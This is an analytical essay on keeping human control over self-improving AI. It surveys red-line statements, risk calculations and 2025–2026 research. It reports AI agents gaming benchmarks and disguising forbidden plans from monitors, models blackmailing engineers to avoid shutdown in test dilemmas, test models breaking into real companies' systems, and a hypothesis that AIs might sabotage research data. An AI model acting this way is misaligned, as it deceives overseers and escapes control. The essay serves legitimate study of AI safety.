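Chinese and Western scientists applied a similar idea to self-improvement at an International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meeting in Beijing in March 2024. In their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to make copies or better versions of itself. They counted building a successor of similar or greater ability as self-improvement. They also wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross this red line. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers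 In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, among the signatories.

Approval and assistance are different requirements. A manager could approve a new model without understanding how the AI had made it, but assistance requires a person to contribute to the work. On a strict reading, fully automated AI research would violate the assistance requirement even if someone approved every model.

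In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, made a broader demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 70,000 people have signed it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the varied first signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

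The ban would cover development as well as release, whoever does the research. The consensus it requires may be hard to reach, because scientists would have to agree about systems that nobody has built, and tests on weaker systems may not show how stronger ones behave. Supporters can answer that disagreement about whether a system can be controlled is a good reason not to build it.

Two weeks later, on November 6, OpenAI published its own version in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). It wrote that people must be able to "robustly align and control" superintelligent systems before anyone deploys them, and called this obvious. It also raised the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to recursive self-improvement. However, the condition applies to deployment, and if that means release to customers, a company could meet it while superintelligent systems built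 their successors in-house. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it.

Suleyman, who by then ran Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) on the same day. He defined containing a system as securing and controlling it, and aligning it as making it care enough about humans not to harm them. Because a superintelligence could keep improving itself, he wrote, people would have to do both "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He added that nobody he had met had a reassuring explanation of how to do this.

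In January 2026, as LatestLY reported, he urged the industry to put containment before full alignment. This order is practical because engineers can test whether a system can reach the internet even if they don't know its values, for which they have no comparable test. Containment can fail too, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

Chan and colleagues make a more cautious case, treating the loss of human oversight as one of three ways an intelligence explosion could increase the risks from AI. They want policymakers to weigh those risks against the drawbacks of delay and the chance that powers meant to prevent them will be abused. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed that July, warns that AI capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026)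 reports that by September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing of frontier models.

### Why control would have to last

Most of these statements give few reasons. Chan and colleagues, Pachocki and Anthropic give more, and their reasons are largely independent of one another, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

One argument for keeping humans in control is that an AI system can pass its flaws to its successor. A system that does AI research may choose the training data, write the code and grade the successor's answers. If it has learned to prefer work that looks successful to work that is correct, its grades may teach the successor the same preference. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound in this way, "growing more frequent but less understood". But good behaviour might be passed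 on too, and nobody has yet observed a long chain of frontier models to see which effect is stronger.

Aims could also drift even if the parent system's aims are good. Pachocki describes how a model whose reasoning seems aligned can, if trained hard on very difficult objectives, learn to bend its good-sounding reasoning to fit whatever achieves them. Every generation would need a lot of this training to become more capable, so the aims could change each time.

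Chan and colleagues warn that people might also lose the skill to notice problems. Researchers usually learn to judge experiments by running them, and AI agents are now taking over that work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore", though this is only one person's impression. A company could deliberately maintain these skills, as airlines do by making pilots practise flying by hand, but it would have to pay people to do work that its agents do faster.

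Some mistakes may be impossible to undo. A company that trains a bad model can normally return to the previous one, but not if the model is running on computers the company doesn't control, or if the company can no longer operate without it. Chan and colleagues describe a possible future where AI systems form persistent networks outside their operators' infrastructure and act against human interests. They think that, at the extreme, this could lead to human extinction. Advocates say humans must keep control throughout because losing it even once could be permanent.

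Speed is a problem for institutions as well as for researchers. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up threats more than defences. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so they might keep pace. This is more an argument for going slowly than for control, because people could control every system and still have too little time to adapt.

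The most important reason for humans to keep control is that nobody can yet verify that an AI system has good values. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment (trying to achieve the goal someone has set) from value alignment (holding to general principles in unfamiliar situations or under conflicting instructions). Developers can test goal alignment by setting goals, but value alignment concerns situations that have not come up yet, including those in which the system believes nobody is watching. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will apply its training to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

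He also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. If researchers could one day check a system's values as reliably as engineers check the strength of a bridge, the other reasons would be much weaker. People could then decide to hand over the research to a system they had good reason to trust. The case for control is therefore strongest while the science of alignment is weak, and it doesn't by itself show that humans must keep control forever.

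### Twenty generations

Small risks add up over a long chain of successors, and a simple calculation shows how much repairs could help. Suppose that each generation of AI has a probability q of losing the aims its developers intended, and that overseers find and repair a share c of these failures before the next generation. The chance that the aims survive n generations is:

P = (1 − q × (1 − c))^n

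If each generation keeps the intended aims with probability 0.95, the chance of failure in each generation, q, is 0.05. Without repairs, the probability that all twenty generations keep the aims is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If overseers repair nine in ten failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure in each generation falls to 0.005, and the probability that all twenty keep the aims rises to 0.995^20, or about 0.90. At three months per generation, twenty generations would take five years.

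| Chance that one generation keeps the aims | Twenty generations without repairs | Twenty generations with nine in ten failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The 0.95 is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would probably consider it far too high. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If each generation had only a 50% chance of keeping the intended aims, the chain would be more likely than not to fail, even with very good overseers. An optimist might choose 0.999, and then overseers would add less than two percentage points to the chain's chance of success.

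The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they might not be, because developers would probably use similar training methods each time. If a method works either in every generation or in none, a 95% chance that it works gives the whole chain a 95% chance too, rather than 36%. The calculation may be too pessimistic in this respect.

This estimate may be too optimistic about the overseers. If they gradually lose their expertise and their repair rate falls evenly from 90% in the first generation to zero in the twentieth, the chance of success drops from 0.90 to about 0.57. Better tools could instead raise their repair rate.

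The formula also treats aims as either intact or lost, though they can change by degrees, and it treats every failure that the overseers miss as permanent. Suppose instead that the overseers have an even chance of finding and repairing a missed failure in each later generation. The chance that the twentieth generation has the intended aims then rises from 0.90 to about 0.99, although some earlier generations may have gone wrong. Being able to correct mistakes late therefore helps a lot, provided that the failed systems haven't done irreparable harm in the meantime.

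### Aligned systems that correct themselves

The formula's result does not depend on who makes the repairs. If each AI system found and fixed nine in ten of its successor's failures, the chain would have a 90% chance of success with no people involved. Anthropic considers such a future possible, with models that either solve alignment themselves or stop. Fortune reports that some people think recursive self-improvement could produce a breakthrough in AI safety, and Chan and colleagues also expect that AI might speed up safety research.

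AI systems can already find some mistakes that experts miss. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on its website for Claude, it found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release and missed the rest. A model's bad aims may be much harder to detect than bugs in ordinary code, particularly for a reviewer with the same faults. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved challenge.

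If each generation of AI checks the next, a generation that loses the intended aims also has no particular reason to restore them in its successor. People outside the chain could still step in several generations later, and so could AI reviewers that a company had trained separately.

The strong version of the control claim goes too far, because a chain of aligned AI systems, each building the next, could produce a good outcome with nobody in charge. The weaker version is easier to defend, because a chain that is going well might look the same from outside as one that hides its failures. Anthropic admits that people may not be able to build and verify the tools needed to distinguish the two.

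If AI systems are aligned, people might lose little by keeping control of them. The economist Gans describes a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues of an AI system with an off switch. In the model, a system that shares a person's interests lets the person keep the switch, because the person may have information the system lacks. This reason weakens as the system learns more, because switching it off is then more likely to be a mistake. But people can rely on the system's superior judgement only if they can tell that it shares their interests.

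### Would AI systems want successors?

Two academics have argued that AI systems would limit self-improvement for their own sake. One of them, the economist Joshua Gans, started from Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which gathers power until it can turn everything into paperclips. His paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models a world in which anyone with more power can take all the resources of anyone with less.

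Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building other, specialised AIs. To become more powerful, the paperclip maker would have to build an AI that specialises in gaining power. It would then face the same control problem with the new AI that people face with the paperclip maker. The new AI would soon be stronger than its maker and could take all its resources, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip maker is better off with the modest number it can already make, so it never switches the new AI on.

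But in the same model, the paperclip maker does switch on AIs that specialise in research. These AIs don't gather power, so the paperclip maker can withhold resources from them and stay in charge. Recursive self-improvement depends on this kind of specialist, so Gans's result gives no reason to expect self-improvement to stop. It is also doubtful that research ability and power would stay separate in practice, because a system that can find better algorithms might find security flaws too. Gans accepts that the safeguard would fail if an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals, and he leaves open whether it could.

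Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made a broader argument that doesn't depend on Gans's assumptions. He argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that the usual reasons for people to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear one. In his example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, but it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value that instead. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI would see it as a dangerous failure because it will divert metal from bending.

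Experiments show that AI systems can learn the wrong goal. Salib describes an AI that learned to open locked chests in a virtual environment that always had more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. It had learned to give keys at least as much weight as chests.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the danger, improving itself and aligning a successor. He thinks seeing the danger is easiest, because most people can do it and GPT-4 could already explain the argument. He considers improving AI harder, and aligning a more capable system harder still. He therefore predicts that AI systems of roughly human ability would prefer to stop improving themselves until they had solved alignment, which would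 give people time to solve it too. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, AI systems wouldn't need to pause, but people would probably have solved it as well.

No such pause has happened so far. AI systems now match or beat skilled people on many research engineering tasks, and METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. This doesn't refute Salib, who predicted a plateau only if the AI systems got their way. Today's models write the code for their successors because people tell them to. Salib says his argument doesn't cover AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, and that people who use such tools to improve AI could create a serious danger. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about the route companies are now taking.

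Even a system that did hold back from improving itself would do so to protect its own goals. If it solved alignment before people did, it could build successors aligned with those goals. Salib expects superhuman systems to solve alignment first, so he warns people not to build them directly.

He also suggests that AI systems might prevent people from making dangerous successors. They could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or mislead them with false results. This sabotage might avert a disaster, but developers would already have lost control of the systems responsible and could not easily tell whether the sabotage was protective or hostile. Salib and Gans mostly give reasons why uncontrolled self-improvement might not happen. Neither describes how it could happen and turn out well for people, so their arguments do little to show that control is unnecessary.

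### Who holds the controls

Even perfect control over AI would leave open the question of who has it. A person who wants to seize power today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that do the same work and always obey would remove that obstacle. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could reduce the human cooperation needed to take or consolidate power. They cite *AI-enabled coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to seize power.

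The danger of a coup comes from success at control, because an AI system that follows every order is a much better tool for one than a system its operator can't fully control. "Humans keep control" could describe a few executives doing as they like, but it is a plausible condition for a good outcome only if it means that the public can hold the people who run AI to account.

Recursive self-improvement makes this problem worse because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state that used an intelligence explosion to get far ahead in military research could upset that balance, and its rivals might attack first to prevent it. Pachocki, whose company would be among the few able to gain such a lead, also worries about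 extreme concentration of power. He expects that a few people with a large computer will be able to do work that used to take thousands of experts.

Governments can also abuse the powers they need to enforce control. Chan and colleagues give the example of rules that let a government slow AI research at every company except one it favours.

Some proposed remedies limit what operators can make AI do. Governments could require AI systems to follow the law, or publish the rules that their own systems follow. A system that refuses unlawful orders is, by design, less controllable by the officials who give them. The harder problem is letting a system refuse to help with a coup without also letting it refuse a legitimate order to shut down. One approach is to ensure that operators can always stop the system but can't make it do whatever they want. Someone would still have to decide what the system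 may do and who can change the rules.

Chan and colleagues note that spreading advanced AI more widely could also preserve the balance between rivals. But more developers would then have systems to contain, and Suleyman wants every laboratory, start-up and government to work on containment together. The *Statement on Superintelligence* deals with part of the problem of power by requiring public support as well as controllability. That would give people a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence, though not necessarily in how its owners use it.

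### The interests of AI systems

Another objection is that control might wrong the AI systems themselves. People who control a system can stop it, copy it, inspect its reasoning and retrain it to have different goals. Doing these things to a person would be a terrible crime. If AI systems have experiences, or interests that matter for their own sake, permanent control over them might be a serious wrong even if it kept humans safe. The number of systems affected could also be enormous, since one company might run the equivalent of millions of researchers.

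Suleyman rejects the premise. Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO calls artificial superintelligence an 'anti-goal'* quotes him as saying of AI systems, "These things don't suffer. They don't feel pain." He thinks they only simulate high-quality conversation. He may be right about current models, but the premise is hard to test. A model trained on human writing could describe feelings whether or not it had any, so its self-reports are weak evidence either way. Even a confident answer about today's models wouldn't settle the question for successors with very different designs.

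The objection counts more against deleting a system or rewriting its aims than against pausing and storing it for a later restart, which seems less serious. It also counts more against control "in perpetuity", as Suleyman puts it, than against control that lasts until people can verify a system's values. Someone who takes the interests of AI seriously could accept temporary control and ask for research into whether the systems can suffer and for limits on how people treat them.

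Uncontrolled self-improvement would not necessarily be good for AI systems either. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running an old model once they have a better one. With rapid self-improvement, each generation could be replaced within months, and a successor with different goals might treat its predecessors worse than people would. Concern for AI systems is therefore more a reason to change how people exercise control, and perhaps to build fewer such systems, than to leave self-improvement uncontrolled.

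### The cost of waiting

Keeping humans in control takes time, and delay does harm. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. If those cures came later, people they would have saved would die.

The deaths that slowing AI research might cause can be roughly compared with those it might prevent. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that slowing the research for a year delays treatments that would have prevented 1% of those deaths, or 600,000. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the extra year of checking would prevent as many expected deaths by reducing its chance by about one in 13,000. Someone who also counts future generations would accept the delay for a smaller reduction. Someone who expects faster AI progress to save ten times as many lives would need a reduction of about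 one in 1,300.

The calculation favours delay only if the delay reduces the risk. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by fixing security flaws before attackers find them. In such cases, waiting could lead to more deaths without making anyone safer. Pachocki still thinks the need for defences must not be used to excuse recklessness.

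Suleyman hopes to avoid much of this trade-off by building systems for particular fields, such as medicine and clean energy, with real limits on their autonomy. He thinks they could provide almost all the benefits and would be easier to contain. If so, controlling self-improvement would mean giving up much less, because patients wouldn't have to wait for a general superintelligence. But he acknowledges that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepts the limits could fall behind one that doesn't.

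## 2025–2026: Evidence on whether control would hold

Trying to keep control of self-improving AI is worth the drawbacks only if people can succeed. Nobody has followed a long chain of frontier models, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments on single steps of such a chain and from a few real failures in 2026.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

AI companies often train models on text that other models wrote. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a flaw can pass to a successor through such text even after people delete the passages that show the flaw.

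Researchers instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They deleted any answer that contained something other than numbers, then trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Students can pick up more than a single word. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes one that learned from a cat-loving teacher's numbers and answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

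Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that earlier training had made broadly misaligned, and deleted numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still answered nearly 10% of innocuous questions with misaligned responses, some of which endorsed violence. Students of ordinary teachers gave misaligned responses less than 1% of the time.

The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing the same base model, or nearly the same one. Numbers from one of OpenAI's models did not pass the trait to a model from another company. A likely explanation is that giving the teacher its trait moves its weights slightly in some direction, and a student that starts from the same weights moves in a similar direction when it learns to imitate the teacher on any material. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single small training step. A student with different starting weights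 would not necessarily move the same way.

A company that pre-trains each generation from scratch should therefore break this link. Flaws could still pass to the next generation through content that people could in principle spot, such as example answers that flatter the user. Within a generation, companies may post-train many versions of one base model, and a hidden trait could spread between them.

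It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a company that trains all of a model's weights might see little of the effect. It has appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA was the cause there. Cloud and colleagues produced something similar in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, which suggests LoRA may not be the whole explanation.

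### Safety research with a score

Even if people can catch inherited flaws, they have to do it as fast as AI systems build new models. The philosopher Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult work in a short time, and that people are too slow and too few to do it alone. If AI systems could do the work as well as the best human experts, safety research could speed up along with everything else.

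Anthropic's April 2026 experiment was an early test of this idea. Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two researchers closed 23%. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A small model labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chat answers, and gets some wrong. A larger model then learns from those labels. If the small model scores 60%, and the larger one scores 75% but would have scored 80% with correct labels, the method has closed three quarters of the gap.

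The comparison was uneven because the researchers spent a week tuning four published methods, while the nine agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that this made the final test more like a practice test, so some of the 97% probably comes from picking attempts that happened to score well.

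Results on other data were more modest. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it still did twice as well as the human-tuned baseline. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which is indistinguishable from noise. They tried only one method and suspect that their way of eliciting the model's judgements was too crude, so this is weak evidence that none of the methods would transfer.

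The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the small model. On coding problems, agents were supposed to judge programs with the small model's help, but they ran the programs instead. The researchers disqualified these entries and patched the test, but the agents then found new ways to cheat.

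Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a task closer to a company's everyday safety work. They chose ten known failures, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and sycophancy (caving in to the user's opinions). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to correct it by retraining a small open model, with about half an hour on one GPU per attempt. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and an attempt did not count if it significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

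The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The figure was lowest for sycophancy, highest for exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, and 82% for deception. The trained models also improved on a test that the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed something. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' figures is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

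They also ran a smaller trial that comes closer to recursive self-improvement. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the retrained model closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best attempt used only about 2,400 examples.

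So one model can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least against failures people have already named and can measure. The 65% probably overstates what Sonnet 5 achieved, because it was working directly to raise the audit score and the early version had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such gains survive long training on other tasks, which any real successor would go through. They also expect safety to improve more slowly than capability where a failure appears only after days of an agent's work, because each attempt then takes much longer to check.

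A monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main experiments. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but a few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might do much worse against agents that tried harder.

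### Why judging research is harder

A score lets an agent make up for poor judgement with many attempts. If one idea in a hundred works, an agent that tries 150 has a 78% chance of finding at least one that does, and the score shows which. Without a score, the extra attempts help only if the agent can tell good ideas from bad. Developers have the same difficulty when they train that judgement, because they can reward right answers only where they know them.

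A lot of safety research has no score to judge it by. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, give the examples of forecasting the risks from future systems and detecting deception, which depends on working out what a model believes and intends. To measure judgement on such work, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to rate them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings were at least two points apart and about which the researchers were confident.

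Fable 5, the best model, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in about 55 of 92 pairs, or 60% of the time. Other researchers would have done so an estimated 77% of the time. Random guessing would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time, and Baig and colleagues tested many models, so its score may be partly luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. With so few pairs, that may be bad luck, but the test gives no sign that models that are good at agents' tasks also judge research well.

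The test may underrate both the researchers and Fable 5. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no access to web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. The researchers' own judgement looks unreliable too, since they agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. If safety experts can't agree on which work is worth doing, it is hard to say what an AI system should learn from them, or how well they would notice that an automated research programme had gone wrong.

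Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that an automated research programme could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent tried to deceive anyone. The company would need to estimate the next model's overall risk from many pieces of research, and it might underestimate how correlated their errors are. Three studies that each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw would all miss it one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but could all miss it one time in ten if they rested on the same mistaken assumption. Copies of one model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Human researchers also share blind spots, but they did not all learn from the same data.

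Having more people read the agents' work might help less than hoped. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research runs at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. Automated research would also probably use teams of agents, and Anthropic has found that such teams produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

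One hopeful reply is that research with measurable results can improve research that is harder to score. Carlsmith expects automated experiments to be very useful for testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI systems' work. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge problems that have no clear answer. But the agents' methods tended to exploit peculiarities of the data they were developed on, and it would be hard to know whether a method still worked on problems with no answer to check against.

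### Whether trained values carry over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour in training carrying over to new ones. The clearest success comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. In earlier tests, Anthropic had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal or avoid shutdown by doing something wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the versions used here. The researchers tried several kinds of further training:

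| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Surprisingly, the advice data in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the test. In the advice data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks, whereas in the test the AI itself faces it and has to act. The model trained on the advice data also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude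 should behave), the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. A large enough set of these reduced the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller experiments, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training directly on dilemmas like the test was inefficient and, worse, lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour without lowering the rate found in separate audits. The company would have lost a warning sign while most of the problem remained. This is a danger for a chain of self-improving systems, because an automated researcher instructed only to improve a safety score would have a strong incentive to train this way.

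Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. Developers can use such documents to steer how a model generalizes. The finding also means that a successor may not share its predecessor's values even if it receives the same alignment training.

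In December 2026, Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, took the other side of this debate. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The May results, also from Anthropic, don't contradict him, since Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with older and smaller models and a few kinds of misbehaviour. They also didn't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. Some alignment training carries over to new contexts, but much of it apparently doesn't, and developers often find out only afterwards whether it has.

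It may also become harder to tell whether control would hold. Developers can read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's, although Pachocki considers Astra better aligned. Lindsey's team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activity directly, which could let people see more than they can now. If that work fails, people may have to rely more on models' behaviour just as it becomes less informative.

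### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further case, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026).

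In September Anthropic published an assessment of its original three cases and a fourth it had found since. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup made this untrue. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models tried to conceal anything in these four cases, and has agreed to let METR investigate independently. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

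The models were doing the kind of task they had been given, not rebelling against their operators. They lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, and in Anthropic's four cases a human error had made the behavior possible. But containment is supposed to hold when a model behaves badly, and a capable model will sometimes behave badly just as a person makes a mistake.

The incidents also tested whether a company can see what its models have done. Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,000 test transcripts, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that this search missed the fourth case. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others, which is somewhat reassuring, though the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar in most of them. People were able to find the cases afterwards and change the tests, which is much of what control requires. That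 would have been harder if the models had hidden what they did, and Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have sometimes tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote of its own tests that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring and signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

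### Arguments that control is impossible

All of this evidence concerns systems that people can still test and stop. Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote the definition of recursive improvement that *ReSI* uses, argues that people will never fully control much more advanced systems. His main argument, in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is that full control would require people to predict, understand and verify what a system will do, and that each of these has limits in principle. For example, Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never causing harm.

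Yampolskiy also uses a paradox to argue that no system can obey every order. If a system is ordered to disobey, obeying the order means disobeying, and disobeying it means doing as it was told.

The best reply to Yampolskiy's theorems is that people don't need control over every possible program, or a system that can follow contradictory orders. Engineers regularly prove things about particular programs that they have designed to be easy to check. An order to stop is not contradictory, and a system that always stopped when told to would provide much of the control that matters, even if nobody could predict what else it would do. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that covers every program and every order, but they don't settle how much control people can have in a given case.

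His argument is stronger as a point about the burden of proof. Today's models are not designed to be easy to check, and nobody has shown that achievable control would be enough. Small risks add up over a chain of successors, so a system that is "not fully controlled" may be a serious problem even when the risk per generation is low.

*Control Inversion* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, relies less on theorems. Aguirre argues that controlling a superintelligence would be a contest against something faster and better at strategy. His more distinctive argument is that people would lose meaningful control even if the system were on their side, because they could not keep up with it. He compares them to a chief executive whose staff all work much faster than she does. If they worked fifty times faster, they would do ten weeks of work in each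 of her working days. She could read only summaries they had written, and most of her decisions would be out of date before she made them. Even loyal employees would work around her to get the company's work done, and she would be in charge in name only.

Real chief executives don't follow most of what their companies do either, but they set limits, hire independent auditors and require approval for the few decisions that can't be undone. The executive in Aguirre's story loses control mainly because nobody at the company has to wait for her approval. A company could make its AI systems wait for a person before they trained a successor or gained access to new computers, and AI auditors could work at the same speed as the systems they check.

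Waiting would put developers at a disadvantage, though, and Aguirre also argues that competition would push companies and governments to hand over more and more decisions. The reply therefore works only if someone can make the developers wait and someone can check the auditors, which might share the flaws of the systems they audit. It is also more convincing for systems that do research at about the level of human experts than for ones far beyond them. The person approving a decision by a far more capable system might not understand the reasons for it. Aguirre argues that people should not build such systems.

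## 2023–2026: Attempts to limit or slow self-improvement

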